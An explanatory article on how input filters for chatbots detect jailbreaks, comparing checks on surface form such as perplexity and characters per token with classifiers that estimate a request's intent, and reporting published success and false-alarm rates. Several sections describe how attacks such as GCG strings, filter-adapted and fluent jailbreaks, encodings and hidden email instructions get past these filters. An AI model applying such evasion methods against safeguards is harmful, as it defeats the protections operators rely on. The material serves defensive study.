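# Should input filters judge the surface form or the inferred intent of a request?

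## What does an input filter do, and what could it judge?

An input filter checks what a user types before a language model answers. Language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, take in text and write text in reply. Developers train them to refuse certain requests, such as those for help with malware or biological weapons, but people keep finding jailbreaks, which are inputs that get a model to do what its safeguards should prevent. A filter adds a barrier outside the model. It can pass a request to the model it protects (the target model), block it, or send it for closer review.

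Some filters flag text that looks unusual, such as a cipher or a long string of random-looking characters. Others estimate what the user is trying to achieve. *SoK* (Hong, Wu and colleagues, 2025), a review of 272 studies of attacks and defences, divides input checks in much the same way, into "prompt analysis", which works from features of the text, and "intention detection", which infers the purpose behind the text. The distinction is less clear in practice, because a filter may seem to judge purpose when it is reacting to vocabulary.

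### Where the filter sits and why it is small

The simplest filters are ordinary code, such as a list of forbidden words. Many of the rest are classifiers, programs that learn from labelled examples to sort text into categories. A guard model is a classifier that is itself a language model and sorts text into safe and unsafe. Anthropic runs classifiers on every user request to two of its 2026 models, Claude Fable 5 and Fable 5.1. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes them as "smaller automated AI systems" that work alongside the model. When a classifier blocked a cybersecurity request to Fable 5, the user got a notice, and a weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8, handled the request instead.

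Filters are small because they check every request, nearly all of them harmless, and each check adds computing and delay. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei et al., 2026) reports that an earlier Anthropic system increased computing by 23% and refused 0.38% of real traffic. To reduce this overhead, the researchers tried a cascade, in which a light classifier looked at every exchange and passed about 10% of them to a second classifier roughly three times its size. A flag from the light classifier only triggers this second check, so its flags can be wrong fairly often. The final system, which adds other techniques, flagged 0.05% of real traffic.

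OpenAI ran into the same constraint with a guard model that reasons before it decides. The model takes a written policy and the content to classify, and returns a conclusion with its reasoning, according to OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard*. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-safeguard-120b* says the larger version has 117 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers that a model learns in training, though only 5.1 billion are active at a time. Even so, the model is hard to run across all content, according to OpenAI's *Technical report Research Preview of gpt-oss-safeguard*, and OpenAI uses smaller, faster classifiers to choose what its own internal version examines. The report also says that a classifier trained on tens of thousands of good examples can still outperform the reasoning model.

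The guard model and the target model both receive text as tokens. A tokenizer splits the text into pieces from a fixed list, and the model processes the number assigned to each piece. A common English word is often a single token, while an unfamiliar string breaks into several. For example, Base64, a public standard for writing any data in letters, digits and a couple of symbols, turns "Disk full" into "RGlzayBmdWxs". This changes the tokens but not the message, and a program can detect the unusual fragments without interpreting them.

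### How a score becomes a decision

Most classifiers produce a score, and the operator picks a threshold above which the filter acts. A false positive is a harmless request that the filter flags, and a false negative is a harmful request that it misses. For a given classifier, lowering the threshold reduces false negatives but increases false positives.

*Jev as an LLM Safety Guardrail* (Cognetti and Krishnamachari, 2026) tested an input filter built on Jev, a model that returns a probability for whatever question a developer sets. The filter was placed in front of a small open model and tested on 970 prompts. Without the filter, the target model answered 73.2% of the 720 prompts labelled harmful and refused 1.2% of the 250 harmless ones. When the filter blocked every prompt scoring 0.5 or more, the share of harmful-labelled prompts answered fell to 2.4%, and the share of harmless prompts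 refused rose to 10.8%. "Answered" means only that the model did not refuse. One of the two researchers read 40 of the unfiltered answers and found 34 harmful. The harmless prompts came from a benchmark full of alarming vocabulary, so ordinary users would probably meet fewer refusals.

They also tried a three-way rule, which let through prompts scoring below 0.3 and blocked those scoring 0.9 or above. For prompts in between, the target model wrote a reply and Jev checked it before release. Under this rule, 5.6% of the harmful prompts were answered and 4.0% of the harmless ones were refused, and 8.1% of all prompts needed the extra check. This trade-off differs from the single threshold's, and whether it is better depends on how harmful a missed attack would be.

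An operator usually chooses a threshold by setting a false-positive budget, say 5%, scoring a collection of harmless prompts, and placing the threshold at the score that only 5% of them exceed. The filter can exceed this budget in use if the collection doesn't resemble real traffic. Tehabsim, Al-Housani and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond AUROC*, calibrated detectors on curated instructions and then ran them on harmless prompts from real users. One detector, which reads the target model's internal activity instead of the text, flagged between 11.6% and 27.2% of the real prompts, depending on the target model, against a budget of 5%. Recalibrating on real prompts brought false positives back to about 5%, but on one of the four target models the average share of attacks caught fell from 96.5% to 57.0%.

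When harmful requests are rare, even a low false-positive rate can produce many more false alarms than real catches. *HiveTraceGuard-Pro* (2026) reports that its compact guard model flagged 7.0% of harmless messages and missed 11.5% of harmful ones on a Russian robustness test. Suppose a service had those error rates and 100 harmful requests in every 100,000. The guard would catch about 88 harmful requests and flag almost 7,000 harmless ones, or 79 false alarms for each real catch. Everyday traffic is likely easier than a robustness test, but the arithmetic explains why Cunningham and colleagues calibrated their classifiers to a budget of 0.1% on a collection of real chatbot conversations. It is also a good reason to treat a guard's verdict as one input to a moderation policy, which is how the *HiveTraceGuard-Pro* paper describes its own guard's verdict.

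Some operators accept false positives on purpose. Anthropic builds in a "safety margin" by having its classifiers flag requests that are probably harmless, so that an attacker who gets slightly past the boundary is still making a low-risk request. For Fable 5, the company made this margin larger than in any earlier launch. In August 2026 it narrowed the margin for biology, and Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) reports that the new version diverted about 85% fewer biology requests to a weaker model in testing. Anthropic achieved this by rewriting the rules that define what the classifier should catch and retraining it to distinguish harmless from risky biology more finely, rather than by adjusting a threshold.

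### Characters, wording and aim

A score does not reveal what produced it. A filter could be reacting to any of three layers of a request.

At the lowest layer, an input filter can check a request's characters, such as whether they are Base64, include invisible symbols or look like language at all. The next layer is the wording, where a filter can check whether readable text mentions killing, poison or hacking. The aim of a request is what an answer would help someone do. Characters and wording both belong to the surface of a request, since either can change while the aim stays the same. For example, "How do I stop this process?" and "How do I kill this process?" are the same question to a programmer.

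A filter that people describe as judging intent may be reacting to wording. In the Jev experiment, the harmless question "How do I best choke an opponent in Judo?" scored 0.88 for harmfulness, while a question about shooting a local politician scored 0.47, low enough to pass the 0.5 threshold. A filter that reliably judged intent would not have scored the judo question higher, though two examples cannot show what Jev responds to in general.

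Ordinary test sets make it hard to separate surface form from intent. In *OpenSafeIntent*, Uppaal, Lyu and colleagues (2026) point out that malicious test prompts are often more technical or more specific than harmless ones, so a model that treats them differently may be reacting to topic or phrasing. They studied models that answer requests, but the same objection applies to filters. To address it, they wrote benign, ambiguous and malicious versions of each task, keeping the subject and level of detail as constant as possible.

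### Two meanings of "intent"

"Intent" can mean either the goal a text expresses or the private purpose of the person who typed it. A filter that has only the text can at most estimate the expressed goal.

*Claude's Constitution* (2026), Anthropic's document on how Claude should behave, illustrates the difference with an example. Claude should explain how to whittle a knife if someone asks, but decline if the person adds that the knife is for killing a relative. A filter could catch this stated goal, but a would-be killer can leave it out, which makes the request identical to a hobbyist's. Anthropic therefore asks Claude to imagine 1,000 different people sending the same message and to choose the reply that works best as a policy for all of them. This advice is for the target model, but a filter without further context also has to give identical messages the same verdict.

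Even the goal a prompt expresses has to be partly guessed. Ferrao, Müller-Hof and colleagues (2026), in *Paved with True Intents*, asked people to read difficult prompts, write one sentence on what the user was after "from the prompt alone", and label the prompt for harm. Where several people labelled the same prompt, their agreement on safe versus harmful had a Cohen's kappa of 0.55, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The study used prompts that an earlier classifier could not label confidently, so agreement on everyday requests should be higher, but for the difficult ones there are no undisputed labels to train a filter on.

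### One example, four cases

The table uses the example of a developer whose server keeps failing. It sorts requests by form and expressed aim, and compares a form filter, which checks only for unusual characters, with an intent filter, which estimates the aim.

| | Harmless aim | Harmful aim |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary text | The developer asks in plain English why the disk keeps filling up. Both filters should pass it. | Someone asks in fluent English for help in a prohibited category, such as malware. The form filter passes it; the intent filter should block it. |
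| Encoded text | The developer pastes a log file with Base64 fields and asks what went wrong. The form filter flags it; the intent filter should pass it. | Someone asks for the same prohibited help in Base64. The form filter flags it; the intent filter can block it on its aim only if it can read it. |

The filters give different results for the encoded log file and the fluent harmful request. Company policy supports allowing the developer's log file. Anthropic lists debugging and log analysis among the activities that Fable 5's cybersecurity classifiers should leave alone, and it regards any blocks there as likely false positives. The Model Spec, OpenAI's (2025) guidelines for how its models should behave, treats encoding and formatting a user's own text as ordinary tasks, even when the text is sensitive, partly because many other tools can do the same. But Anthropic's list of prohibited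 uses includes obfuscation that helps attackers evade security software, so the same operation can be allowed or prohibited depending on its purpose.

How much the disagreement matters depends on who uses the service. Programmers send a coding assistant encoded strings all day, so a form filter that blocked those strings would be close to useless. Children may send a homework helper hardly any, so a filter there could flag every one and disrupt few legitimate requests.

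### The case for each side

The first argument for judging form is that it takes little computation. A few lines of code can spot a long run of Base64, with no guard model and no knowledge of chemistry or computer security. The check gives the same result each time, and a cover story about a novel or a school project does not stop it from detecting the encoded text. It can also flag disguised text that no available filter can decode. However, it cannot detect a dangerous request written in ordinary English. Tehabsim and colleagues note that many jailbreaks change a prompt's wording and structure but keep its harmful purpose, which limits any check that relies on surface cues alone.

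The argument for judging intent is that the policies are about intent. OpenAI forbids its models to give "detailed, actionable steps" for activities that are illicit or could hurt people. That rule depends on what an answer would enable, not on how the question is spelled. Anthropic wants Claude to avoid judging a request harmful from "superficial features". Estimating intent takes more computation and requires a system that can understand the request, and even that system may still react to alarming words. But a form filter used alone enforces a proxy for the policy, and its false positives fall mostly on people whose ordinary work involves code, logs and encodings.

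## How well does spotting unusual text work?

A filter that judges form needs a measure of how unusual a text is. One is perplexity, which measures how improbable the text is according to a language model. Another is the average number of characters per token, which takes only a tokenizer and a division to compute. Perplexity works well for detecting machine-made gibberish, and characters per token works well for detecting common encodings. Both miss harmful requests in fluent English and flag some harmless text that looks odd.

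### How perplexity works

A language model goes through a text one token at a time and gives every possible next token a probability. Perplexity summarises how improbable the actual tokens were. Pratap, Kasyap and Tripathy (2026), in *Breaking the Assumptions*, an audit of jailbreak defences, define the perplexity of a text with n tokens as:

PPL = exp( −(1/n) × (log p₁ + log p₂ + … + log pₙ) )

Each p is the probability the model gave a token based on all the tokens before it. The formula averages the logarithms of these probabilities, changes the sign and undoes the logarithm. Suppose a text has four tokens with probabilities of 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and 1/4. Multiplying their reciprocals (2, 4, 8 and 4) gives 256, whose fourth root is 4, so the perplexity is 4. The perplexity would be the same if each token had been one of four equally likely options.

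Ordinary prose has low perplexity because grammar and context make the next word fairly predictable. A string of random-looking characters usually has high perplexity. A perplexity filter uses a reference model to compute a text's perplexity and flags any text above a threshold. Perplexity depends on the reference model, so a threshold that suits one model may be wrong for another.

Perplexity can track spelling more closely than meaning. *Revisiting Character-level Adversarial Attacks for Language Models* (2024) gives an example using GPT-2, a language model OpenAI released in 2019. Changing "This film is good" to "This film is bad" raises the perplexity from about 137 to about 237, while misspelling "good" as "goodd" raises it to 1,045.

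A perplexity score of 1,045 would be enough to trigger a well-known early filter, which Gabriel Alon and Michael Kamfonas designed in 2023 to catch an attack called GCG. In this attack, a program searches for a string that makes the target model comply and adds it to a harmful request. The string looks like scrambled word fragments and symbols. Pratap and colleagues report that nearly 90% of these strings had a perplexity above 1,000. Harmless text can also score that high, so Alon and Kamfonas added a small classifier that weighs a text's length along with its perplexity.

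### Catching a short odd passage

Averaging perplexity over a long, normal prompt can hide a little gibberish inside it. If a prompt has 90 ordinary tokens with a perplexity of 20 and ten odd tokens with a perplexity of 10,000, its overall perplexity is only about 37, because the formula averages logarithms.

A sliding window solves this problem. The filter computes the perplexity of tokens 1 to 10, then of tokens 2 to 11, and so on to the end, and flags the prompt if any window's perplexity exceeds the threshold. In the example, the window that covers the ten unusual tokens has a perplexity of 10,000, however much normal text surrounds it.

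But a long prompt has many windows, and any one of them can cause a false alarm. A single web address or product code could trigger one. A prompt of 500 tokens has 491 windows of ten tokens. If each had a 1 in 10,000 chance of exceeding the threshold by accident, the filter would flag up to 4.9% of harmless prompts of that length.

*Baseline Defenses for Adversarial Attacks Against Aligned Language Models* (Jain, Schwarzschild and colleagues, 2023) tested a plain filter and a windowed one against GCG on five small open models. Without a filter, the attack succeeded between 4% and 96% of the time, depending on the model. The plain filter let through at most 1% of the attack prompts, and the windowed filter stopped all of them.

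They set each threshold at the highest score found in AdvBench, a collection of harmful requests in plain English, so both filters passed every one of those requests without an added attack string. The filters could detect the strange text of an attack string, but only the target model's own training could make it refuse the plain request.

### What happened when attackers adapted

An attacker who knows about the filter can look for less unusual strings. Jain and colleagues simulated this by having the search program aim for low perplexity as well as a harmful answer. The resulting strings almost always passed the plain filter, but only about 20% passed the windowed one. By that point, the attack worked about as well as sending the harmful request with no string. The search methods of 2023 could not achieve both aims, and the researchers left open whether better methods would.

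Better attacks can get past perplexity filters. In *An Interpretable N-gram Perplexity Threat Model for Large Language Model Jailbreaks*, Boreiko, Panfilov and colleagues (2024) adapted five existing attacks to these filters. They tested the strongest one on 50 harmful requests to a version of Llama 2, an open model from Meta. It succeeded 90% of the time without a filter and 62% of the time against a windowed filter like the one from 2023. The adapted attack needed about seven times as much computing.

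They also built a filter that needs less computing because it replaces the language model with a table of counts. The table records how often each token follows each other token in a trillion tokens of text. The filter flags any stretch of eight tokens with a perplexity above 38,276, a limit that lets 99.9% of natural text through. It stopped nearly all GCG strings that weren't adapted to evade it. But the strongest adapted attack again succeeded 62% of the time, and this time it needed only about 1.5 times the usual computing.

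Part of the difference between the two studies comes from how strict the filters were. The 2024 filters let 99.9% of ordinary text through, while the windowed filter from 2023 flagged about 9% of ordinary instructions. When Boreiko and colleagues tightened their filter to pass only 95% of natural text, the adapted attack struggled to exceed a 25% success rate on Llama 2. A strict perplexity filter can therefore hinder a capable attacker, but few services could accept that many false alarms. At the 99.9% setting, filtering lowered the strongest attack's average success rate across ten models only from 89% to 82%.

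### Counting characters per token

A perplexity filter that uses a language model has to run it on every prompt. *Broken-Token* (Zychlinski and Kainan, 2025) proposes a check for encoded and enciphered text that needs only a tokenizer, which the target model uses anyway.

The method relies on how developers build tokenizers. In byte-pair encoding, a common technique, a program starts with single bytes and repeatedly merges the pair that occurs most often in a large body of text, so common words become single tokens, while an enciphered word, which rarely or never appears there, breaks into short fragments.

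As an example, Zychlinski and Kainan use a 613-character passage from Martin Luther King's "I have a dream" speech. A Caesar cipher that moves each letter three places along the alphabet turns "dream" into "guhdp" and leaves the length unchanged. The tokenizer of GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, splits the two versions as follows:

| Version | Characters | Tokens | Characters per token |
|---|---|---|---|
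| Plain English | 613 | 128 | 4.8 |
| Enciphered | 613 | 294 | 2.1 |

The best threshold for this tokenizer was 2.92, so the filter passes the plain version and flags the enciphered one.

The researchers tested the method on about 20,000 English prompts from seven public collections, rewriting each in five ways: Base64, binary, a Caesar cipher, reversed text and leetspeak, which replaces letters with similar-looking digits. The filter sorted 99.8% of the texts correctly with the GPT-4o tokenizer, and between 99.7% and 99.9% with three other tokenizers. It could recognise encoded text as short as about three tokens. Perplexity scores from three small language models separated normal and encoded prompts much less clearly. One possible reason is that some encoded text is fairly predictable. Binary text, for instance, uses only two digits, so there are few options for what comes next.

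The published figures imply that the filter flags about 0.8% of normal prompts, four times the 0.2% that its overall accuracy of 99.8% might suggest. The full test had five encoded versions of every normal prompt, so mistakes on normal prompts barely affected the overall accuracy. The researchers also compared the normal prompts with one encoding at a time, so that half the texts were normal. In these comparisons, accuracy with the GPT-4o tokenizer was 99.6% for Base64, binary, the Caesar cipher and leetspeak alike. Such different encodings would be unlikely to give identical results unless nearly all the mistakes were on the normal prompts, which were the same in each comparison. If so, an error rate of 0.4% across all the texts means that the filter flagged about 0.8% of the normal ones.

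### "Encoded" does not mean "harmful"

The test labelled texts as "original" or "obfuscated". One of the seven collections consists of instructions about the computer game Dota 2, and the test counted the filter as correct when it flagged one of these in Base64. It would also count the filter as correct for passing a plain-English request for malware. The 99.8% therefore measures how well the filter recognises encoding, not how many harmful requests a service would stop.

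The harmless text in the test may also have been easier to classify than real traffic. None of the seven collections consists of code, log files or web addresses, which all contain strings that tokenizers break into short pieces. The researchers also did not test custom ciphers, which they list as a separate kind of attack.

Other writing systems cause a more basic problem. A Chinese character often carries as much meaning as an English word, so a token that covers a whole word may contain only one or two characters. Ordinary Chinese therefore looks enciphered by the English threshold. Zychlinski and Kainan found a similar overlap for Arabic.

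Their solution is to run a second tokenizer that handles these scripts badly, such as GPT-2's. It splits many Chinese characters into fragments, and each fragment becomes at least one character when decoded separately. For example, the Chinese for "How are you?" has three characters, not counting punctuation, and GPT-2's tokenizer splits it into six tokens. Decoding those tokens separately produces at least six characters, at least twice the original length. English text stays the same length when decoded this way. A ratio of decoded to original length above 1 therefore shows that a text is in another script, so the filter can avoid mistaking it for a cipher.

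This removes the false alarms on ordinary Chinese and Arabic, but leaves the filter with no tested way to recognise encoded text in those scripts. The filter also identifies scripts rather than languages, so it would treat Finnish, which uses the Latin alphabet, like English.

The filter can also miss a prompt that is only partly encoded. If a prompt has 900 characters of normal English at 4.8 characters per token and 100 enciphered characters at 2.1, it averages about 4.2, well above the threshold of 2.92, so the filter passes it. Zychlinski and Kainan suggest a sliding window of five tokens, but they illustrate it with one mixed text and give no error rate. A window that short would probably also flag unusual surnames, serial numbers and the Base64 fields in a developer's log file.

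### Harmful requests in fluent text

Some jailbreaks use normal sentences to put a request inside a story or ask the model to play a character. Alon and Kamfonas acknowledged that their perplexity filter fails on prompts written by people.

Pratap and colleagues measured this gap. They tried 100 jailbreak prompts, mainly from public sources such as Reddit and GitHub, on six open models. A perplexity filter with a ten-token window flagged none of the prompts at any of five thresholds. They report this as zero detections in 3,000 records, but they count each prompt once for every combination of model and threshold, so the result rests on 100 different prompts. The jailbreak succeeded in 346 of the records, nearly all of them on two models, because the other four refused almost everything.

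A stricter threshold would not have helped, because the attack prompts scored no higher than ordinary text. Any threshold low enough to catch them would also have flagged most harmless traffic. Nobody had adjusted these ready-made prompts to get past this filter.

Automated attacks that produced readable text were weak at first. In tests by Boreiko and colleagues, AutoDAN, a method from 2023, succeeded 22% of the time on average across ten models. Requiring it to pass their filter lowered that only to 19%. Gibberish attacks that the researchers had adapted to the filter did better than the readable ones.

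By 2025, automated attacks could be both fluent and effective. *Logit-Gap Steering* (Li and Liu, 2025) reports a median perplexity of 23 for its attack text, compared with 29,885 for GCG strings. A filter with a perplexity threshold of 1,000 cut the success rate of the GCG attacks from 64.7% to 1.0%, but reduced the success rate of the fluent attacks only from 76.9% to 76.0%.

In *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections*, Shi, Lin and colleagues (2025) at Google found the same pattern in a different setting. They studied attacks in which someone hides instructions in an email for Google's Gemini model to follow when it reads the user's inbox. The filter for unusual text therefore checked the email, not the user's request. Against an attack that produces unreadable strings, it detected 75% of cases on one Gemini 1.5 model, with no false alarms in a set of harmless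 emails. On a larger version, it detected 68%, with a false positive rate of 1%. In further tests, a window of 20 tokens worked best, detecting about 90% at the same false positive rate.

Two other attacks in the study wrote their hidden instructions in natural language, which did not markedly raise perplexity. With the threshold again set for a false positive rate of 1%, the most effective attack on Gemini 2.0 still succeeded more than 90% of the time. Hidden instructions in an email differ from a user's own request, so these percentages may not apply to an input filter. An input filter based on perplexity would still have the same weakness, because a fluent sentence has low perplexity whoever writes it.

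### Harmless text that looks odd

Plenty of ordinary text is hard to predict. Shi and colleagues note that code, web addresses and mathematics naturally have high perplexity, and they warn that a single threshold may not suit every topic. For example, a model can't predict the random identifier at the end of a web address. A sliding window makes the filter more likely to flag such harmless text, because it scores the identifier separately from the rest of the prompt.

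Everyday instructions can also trigger these filters. When Jain and colleagues ran theirs on AlpacaEval, a collection of such instructions, the plain filter flagged an average of 6.3% and the windowed filter 8.9%. The windowed filter flagged 2.5% when one model computed the perplexity and 16.2% when another did. Jain and colleagues concluded that dropping one in ten harmless requests would be "untenable".

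People who write in languages other than English can fare much worse. Boreiko and colleagues built their count-based filter from mostly English text, then ran it on 300 requests that they had translated into 12 languages.

| Language | Script | Share flagged |
|---|---|---|
| English (original) | Latin | 0.3% |
| Finnish | Latin | 68.7% |
| Hungarian | Latin | 60.3% |
| Polish | Latin | 52.3% |
| Czech | Latin | 51.7% |
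| French | Latin | 37.7% |
| German | Latin | 29.0% |
| Spanish | Latin | 26.3% |
| Turkish | Latin | 17.3% |
| Russian | Cyrillic | 1.0% |
| Japanese | Japanese | 0.3% |
| Korean | Korean | 0.0% |
| Chinese | Chinese | 0.0% |

The requests came from HarmBench, a collection of harmful requests, so these are not strictly false positive rates. But the filter only counts pairs of tokens, and it flagged one of the 300 English originals. The higher rates come from the language, and the filter would probably flag harmless questions of similar length and style at similar rates.

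The filter flagged at least 17% of the requests in every foreign language written in Latin letters and at most 1% in the others. The researchers link the high rates to complex word endings, but the script fits the figures better, because Russian also has complex endings and the filter flagged only 1% of the Russian requests.

A likely explanation is how the filter handles token pairs that it has never counted. It adds one to every count so that no pair has a probability of zero. Llama 2's tokenizer, which the filter uses, has about 32,000 tokens, so an unseen pair gets a probability of about 1 in 32,000 if its first token was rare in the counted text. This corresponds to a perplexity of about 32,000, just below the limit of 38,276. If the first token is a common English fragment, it was counted many times with other continuations, so an unseen pair gets a much lower probability. Finnish has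 many such fragments in unfamiliar combinations. If this explanation is right, the 0% for Chinese does not mean that the filter can distinguish normal Chinese from strange Chinese.

### Why most flags are false alarms

Because harmful requests are rare, most of a form detector's flags can be false alarms even if it is nearly always right about form. In a made-up example, a service receives a million prompts, of which 100 are harmful and encoded, 10,000 are harmless but look odd, and the rest look ordinary. The detector is right about form 99.8% of the time.

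| Kind of prompt | Number | Flags |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful and encoded | 100 | about 100 |
| Harmless but odd | 10,000 | 9,980 |
| Ordinary-looking | 989,900 | about 1,980 |
| Total | 1,000,000 | about 12,060 |

Only about 100 of the 12,060 flags (0.8%) are for harmful requests. The rest are false alarms for the operator, although the text in most of them did look odd.

A more accurate detector would barely change this. Even if it flagged all 10,100 odd prompts and no ordinary ones, 99% of the flagged prompts would be harmless. If it also flagged 0.8% of ordinary prompts, the rate implied by the characters-per-token test, it would flag about 18,000 prompts, of which about 0.6% would be harmful. In both cases, any harmful requests written in fluent English would be among the 989,900 ordinary-looking prompts, and the detector would pass nearly all of those.

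The result depends heavily on the assumed figure of 10,000. The tests of these detectors used prepared collections of prompts and emails, which do not show how often harmless users send encoded text, code or languages other than English. An operator would have to measure this in its own traffic.

Suppose a children's homework helper receives only 100 harmless but odd prompts in a million. The detector then flags about 2,200 prompts, of which only 4.5% are harmful. But blocking all of them would affect about 0.2% of harmless prompts, compared with 1.2% in the first example. The 0.2% is also less than the 0.38% of real traffic that Anthropic's earlier classifier system refused. On such a service, blocking on form alone might be acceptable.

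Attackers who send many prompts also raise the share of flags that are correct. If someone used a program to send 10,000 harmful encoded prompts to the original service, about 45% of the flags would be correct. So a burst of flags from one account is much stronger evidence than a single flag. Jain and colleagues suggest using perplexity this way, as part of a wider effort to identify malicious users.

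### A reason for a closer look

A flag that is wrong 99 times out of 100 can justify checking a request more carefully, but it is a poor reason to refuse one. Jain and colleagues similarly consider their own filter potentially valuable if high-perplexity prompts are passed to other defences instead of discarded.

In the example, the detector flags 1.2% of all prompts, while the cascade that Cunningham and colleagues tried at Anthropic sent about 10% of exchanges to its larger classifier. An operator that can run a second check on that scale can also run one on prompts flagged for their form. Suppose the second check catches nearly all of the harmful prompts among the 12,060 flagged and wrongly blocks 1% of the harmless ones. The service would then block about 100 harmful prompts and 120 harmless ones. Nearly half of the blocks would be correct, compared with fewer than one in a hundred if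 it blocked every flagged prompt.

This calculation assumes that the second check can determine what the text means, perhaps by decoding it first or by waiting for the target model's reply. If it can't, it won't distinguish a developer's log file from a disguised request for malware any better than the form filter does.

Closer checks may also make users wait longer, and they add another chance of a mistaken refusal. With the count-based filter in the language test, about two in three of a Finnish speaker's prompts would get the extra check, compared with almost none of an English speaker's. An operator could reduce the difference by setting a separate threshold for each language, if it has enough harmless prompts in each to calibrate on.

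Sending flagged prompts to a second check doesn't catch harmful requests written in fluent text, because a filter for unusual text never flags them. To catch those, a filter has to examine what users are asking for in ordinary-looking prompts.

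## How does a filter estimate what a request is for?

Developers have four main ways of judging what a request is for. They can train a classifier on examples of harmful and harmless requests, have the target model state a request's purpose before it answers, have a separate model state the purpose, or give a guard model a written policy to apply.

Suppose a developer asks, "Which process should I kill to stop my disk filling up?" The table shows what each method would read and what it might return.

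| Method | Reads | Might return |
|---|---|---|
| Classifier trained from written rules | The request | A score, such as 0.02 |
| Purpose stated first | The request | "The user wants to free up disk space", then an answer |
| Separate intent analyser | The whole conversation | "Benign", a reason and a topic |
| Guard model with a policy | The request and the operator's rules | "Safe", or the number of the broken rule, sometimes with written reasoning |

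### Turning written rules into training examples

*Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) explains how Anthropic built its first system of this kind, to block help with chemical, biological and nuclear weapons. The researchers began with a "constitution", a list of plain-language rules about what to allow and what to block. (Claude's Constitution is a different document.) In an example from Anthropic's summary of the work, recipes for mustard are allowed but recipes for mustard gas are not. The rules about harmless content are meant to stop the classifier from blocking everything that mentions chemistry.

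The researchers turned the rules into a classifier in four steps:

1. A language model with no training to refuse wrote harmful and harmless requests for the categories in the constitution, along with answers.
2. The researchers varied these examples by translating them, paraphrasing them and applying known jailbreak techniques, sometimes several at once. The label stayed the same, so a harmful request in French still counted as harmful.
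3. A language model read descriptions of known jailbreak techniques and wrote new attacks, some of them spread over several messages.
4. The researchers added a pool of ordinary harmless requests and trained a language model to label inputs.

The finished input classifier reads the whole input and gives a verdict without stating the request's purpose. It also judges form in one respect, because it learned to block requests that set up a code with the target model or ask for an answer nobody could understand without seeing the request. Such an answer could get past the system's second classifier, which reads only the model's output.

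OpenAI points out that a classifier trained this way is never given the policy and has to infer it from what the examples labelled unsafe have in common. Those examples may share little more than vocabulary.

Anthropic first tested a prototype by offering up to $15,000 to anyone who could make it answer ten forbidden questions. About 183 active participants spent an estimated 3,000 hours or more trying, and none found a technique that worked for all ten. On a sample of their prompts, a target model with only its own safety training gave a harmful answer 14% of the time. Adding the input classifier cut the rate to 2%, and adding the output classifier too cut it to 0.5%. The 14% rate was low, probably because the attackers had changed their questions so much to get past the classifiers. The prototype also refused about 44% of ordinary Claude traffic, which is far too much for a real product.

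For the improved version, the researchers wrote many more harmless rules, reset the thresholds, added more kinds of variation and used a smaller model as the classifier. They tested it on 10,000 machine-written jailbreak prompts, which included ciphers, translations and some techniques left out of training. The jailbreak success rate fell from 86% to 4.4%. The small rise in refusals on real traffic was within the margin of error, although it was more noticeable on chemistry questions. This test used the input and output classifiers together, so only the prototype's drop from 14% to 2% measures the effect of an input filter alone.

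The trained classifiers also did better than a larger Claude model that was only prompted to classify, even when the prompt asked for step-by-step reasoning or included 32 examples. They blocked more jailbreaks, refused fewer harmless requests and needed less computing. Attackers got past them in a later public demonstration, and Cunningham and colleagues designed their successor partly in response to such weaknesses.

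### Asking the model to state the purpose first

Zhang, Ding and colleagues (2024), in *Intention Analysis Makes LLMs A Good Jailbreak Defender*, argue that the story or role-play in a jailbreak draws the model's attention away from the harmful question inside it. Their method needs no training and makes the target model look for that question before it answers.

In one method, the target model first receives the request with an instruction to identify the essential intention behind it, paying attention to safety, ethics and law. A second instruction is to keep that intention in mind and answer without unsafe content. The target model does this analysis itself, so the method is not strictly an input filter, but a filter could use the same first step.

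Across eight models of the time, Intention Analysis cut the average attack success rate from about 51% to about 2%. On one of them, Vicuna-13B, the rate fell from 82.1% to 1.1%. Asking Vicuna-13B only whether each request was harmful reduced the rate to 42.8%. The two defences differed most against DeepInception, an attack that nests a request inside layers of fiction. It succeeded 98.8% of the time both with no defence and with the yes-or-no question, but never with Intention Analysis.

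The method did much worse against stronger attacks. *Mitigating Jailbreaks with Intent-Aware LLMs* (Yeo, Satapathy and Cambria, 2025) tested it against PAIR, in which another language model keeps rewriting a request until the target model complies. When the target models wrote out the intent of these requests, they often missed the hidden harm and then complied.

Yeo and colleagues' method, Intent-FT, trains a model to state the intent behind a request correctly. They gave a larger "teacher" model 100 disguised harmful requests, each paired with its plain version. For each pair, the teacher wrote out how to get from the disguised request to the plain one, followed by a safe reply. They then trained the target model to produce the same text from the disguised request alone.

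The training also included 500 harmless requests with their intentions, so that the model would not treat the exercise as a sign of danger. None of the written intentions labelled a request as safe or harmful, because the researchers worried that a model that wrongly wrote "harmful" would then refuse a harmless request.

The table shows how often PAIR succeeded on 100 harmful requests:

| Target model | No defence | Intention Analysis | Intent-FT |
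|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 88% | 32% | 19% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 99% | 89% | 22% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 98% | 60% | 40% |

An attack counted as successful only if a judging model gave the answer the maximum harmfulness score of 10, so the figures leave out answers that were only partly harmful. No attack succeeded more than 49% of the time against Intent-FT. That is a large improvement, but an attacker who succeeds on two requests in five still has a usable method. Without any attack, all three models refused all 100 requests.

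### Giving the job to a separate model

A separate intent analyser can protect a target model that the operator cannot retrain. *Proactive Defense Against LLM Jailbreak* (Zhao, Peng and colleagues, 2025) uses one as the first stage of a larger system. The analyser reads the latest message together with the whole conversation, because a user can spread a harmful request over several messages that each look harmless. It returns a verdict (malicious or benign), a reason and a short topic. Its instructions include a warning that harmless requests can also show suspicious patterns.

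The analyser runs several times and takes a vote. If neither verdict leads by at least two votes, as in a three-to-two split, the analyser reconsiders the request, given the reasons for both verdicts. A four-to-one vote would stand. Voting reduces random mistakes but not those the model makes every time, which are the kind an attacker looks for.

When the analyser judges a request malicious, the full system returns a fake answer that looks harmful but contains nothing useful, so that an automated attacker stops trying. The researchers also tested the analyser alone, as a filter that refuses malicious requests. They ran two strong automated attacks on GPT-4.1 mini, using four collections of harmful requests. The filter reduced the average attack success rate from 89% to 61%, with rates in individual tests ranging from 48% to 78%. On a larger collection of 3,817 requests, with an open OpenAI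 model as the target, an attack that works over several messages succeeded 88.7% of the time without the analyser and 86.6% with it.

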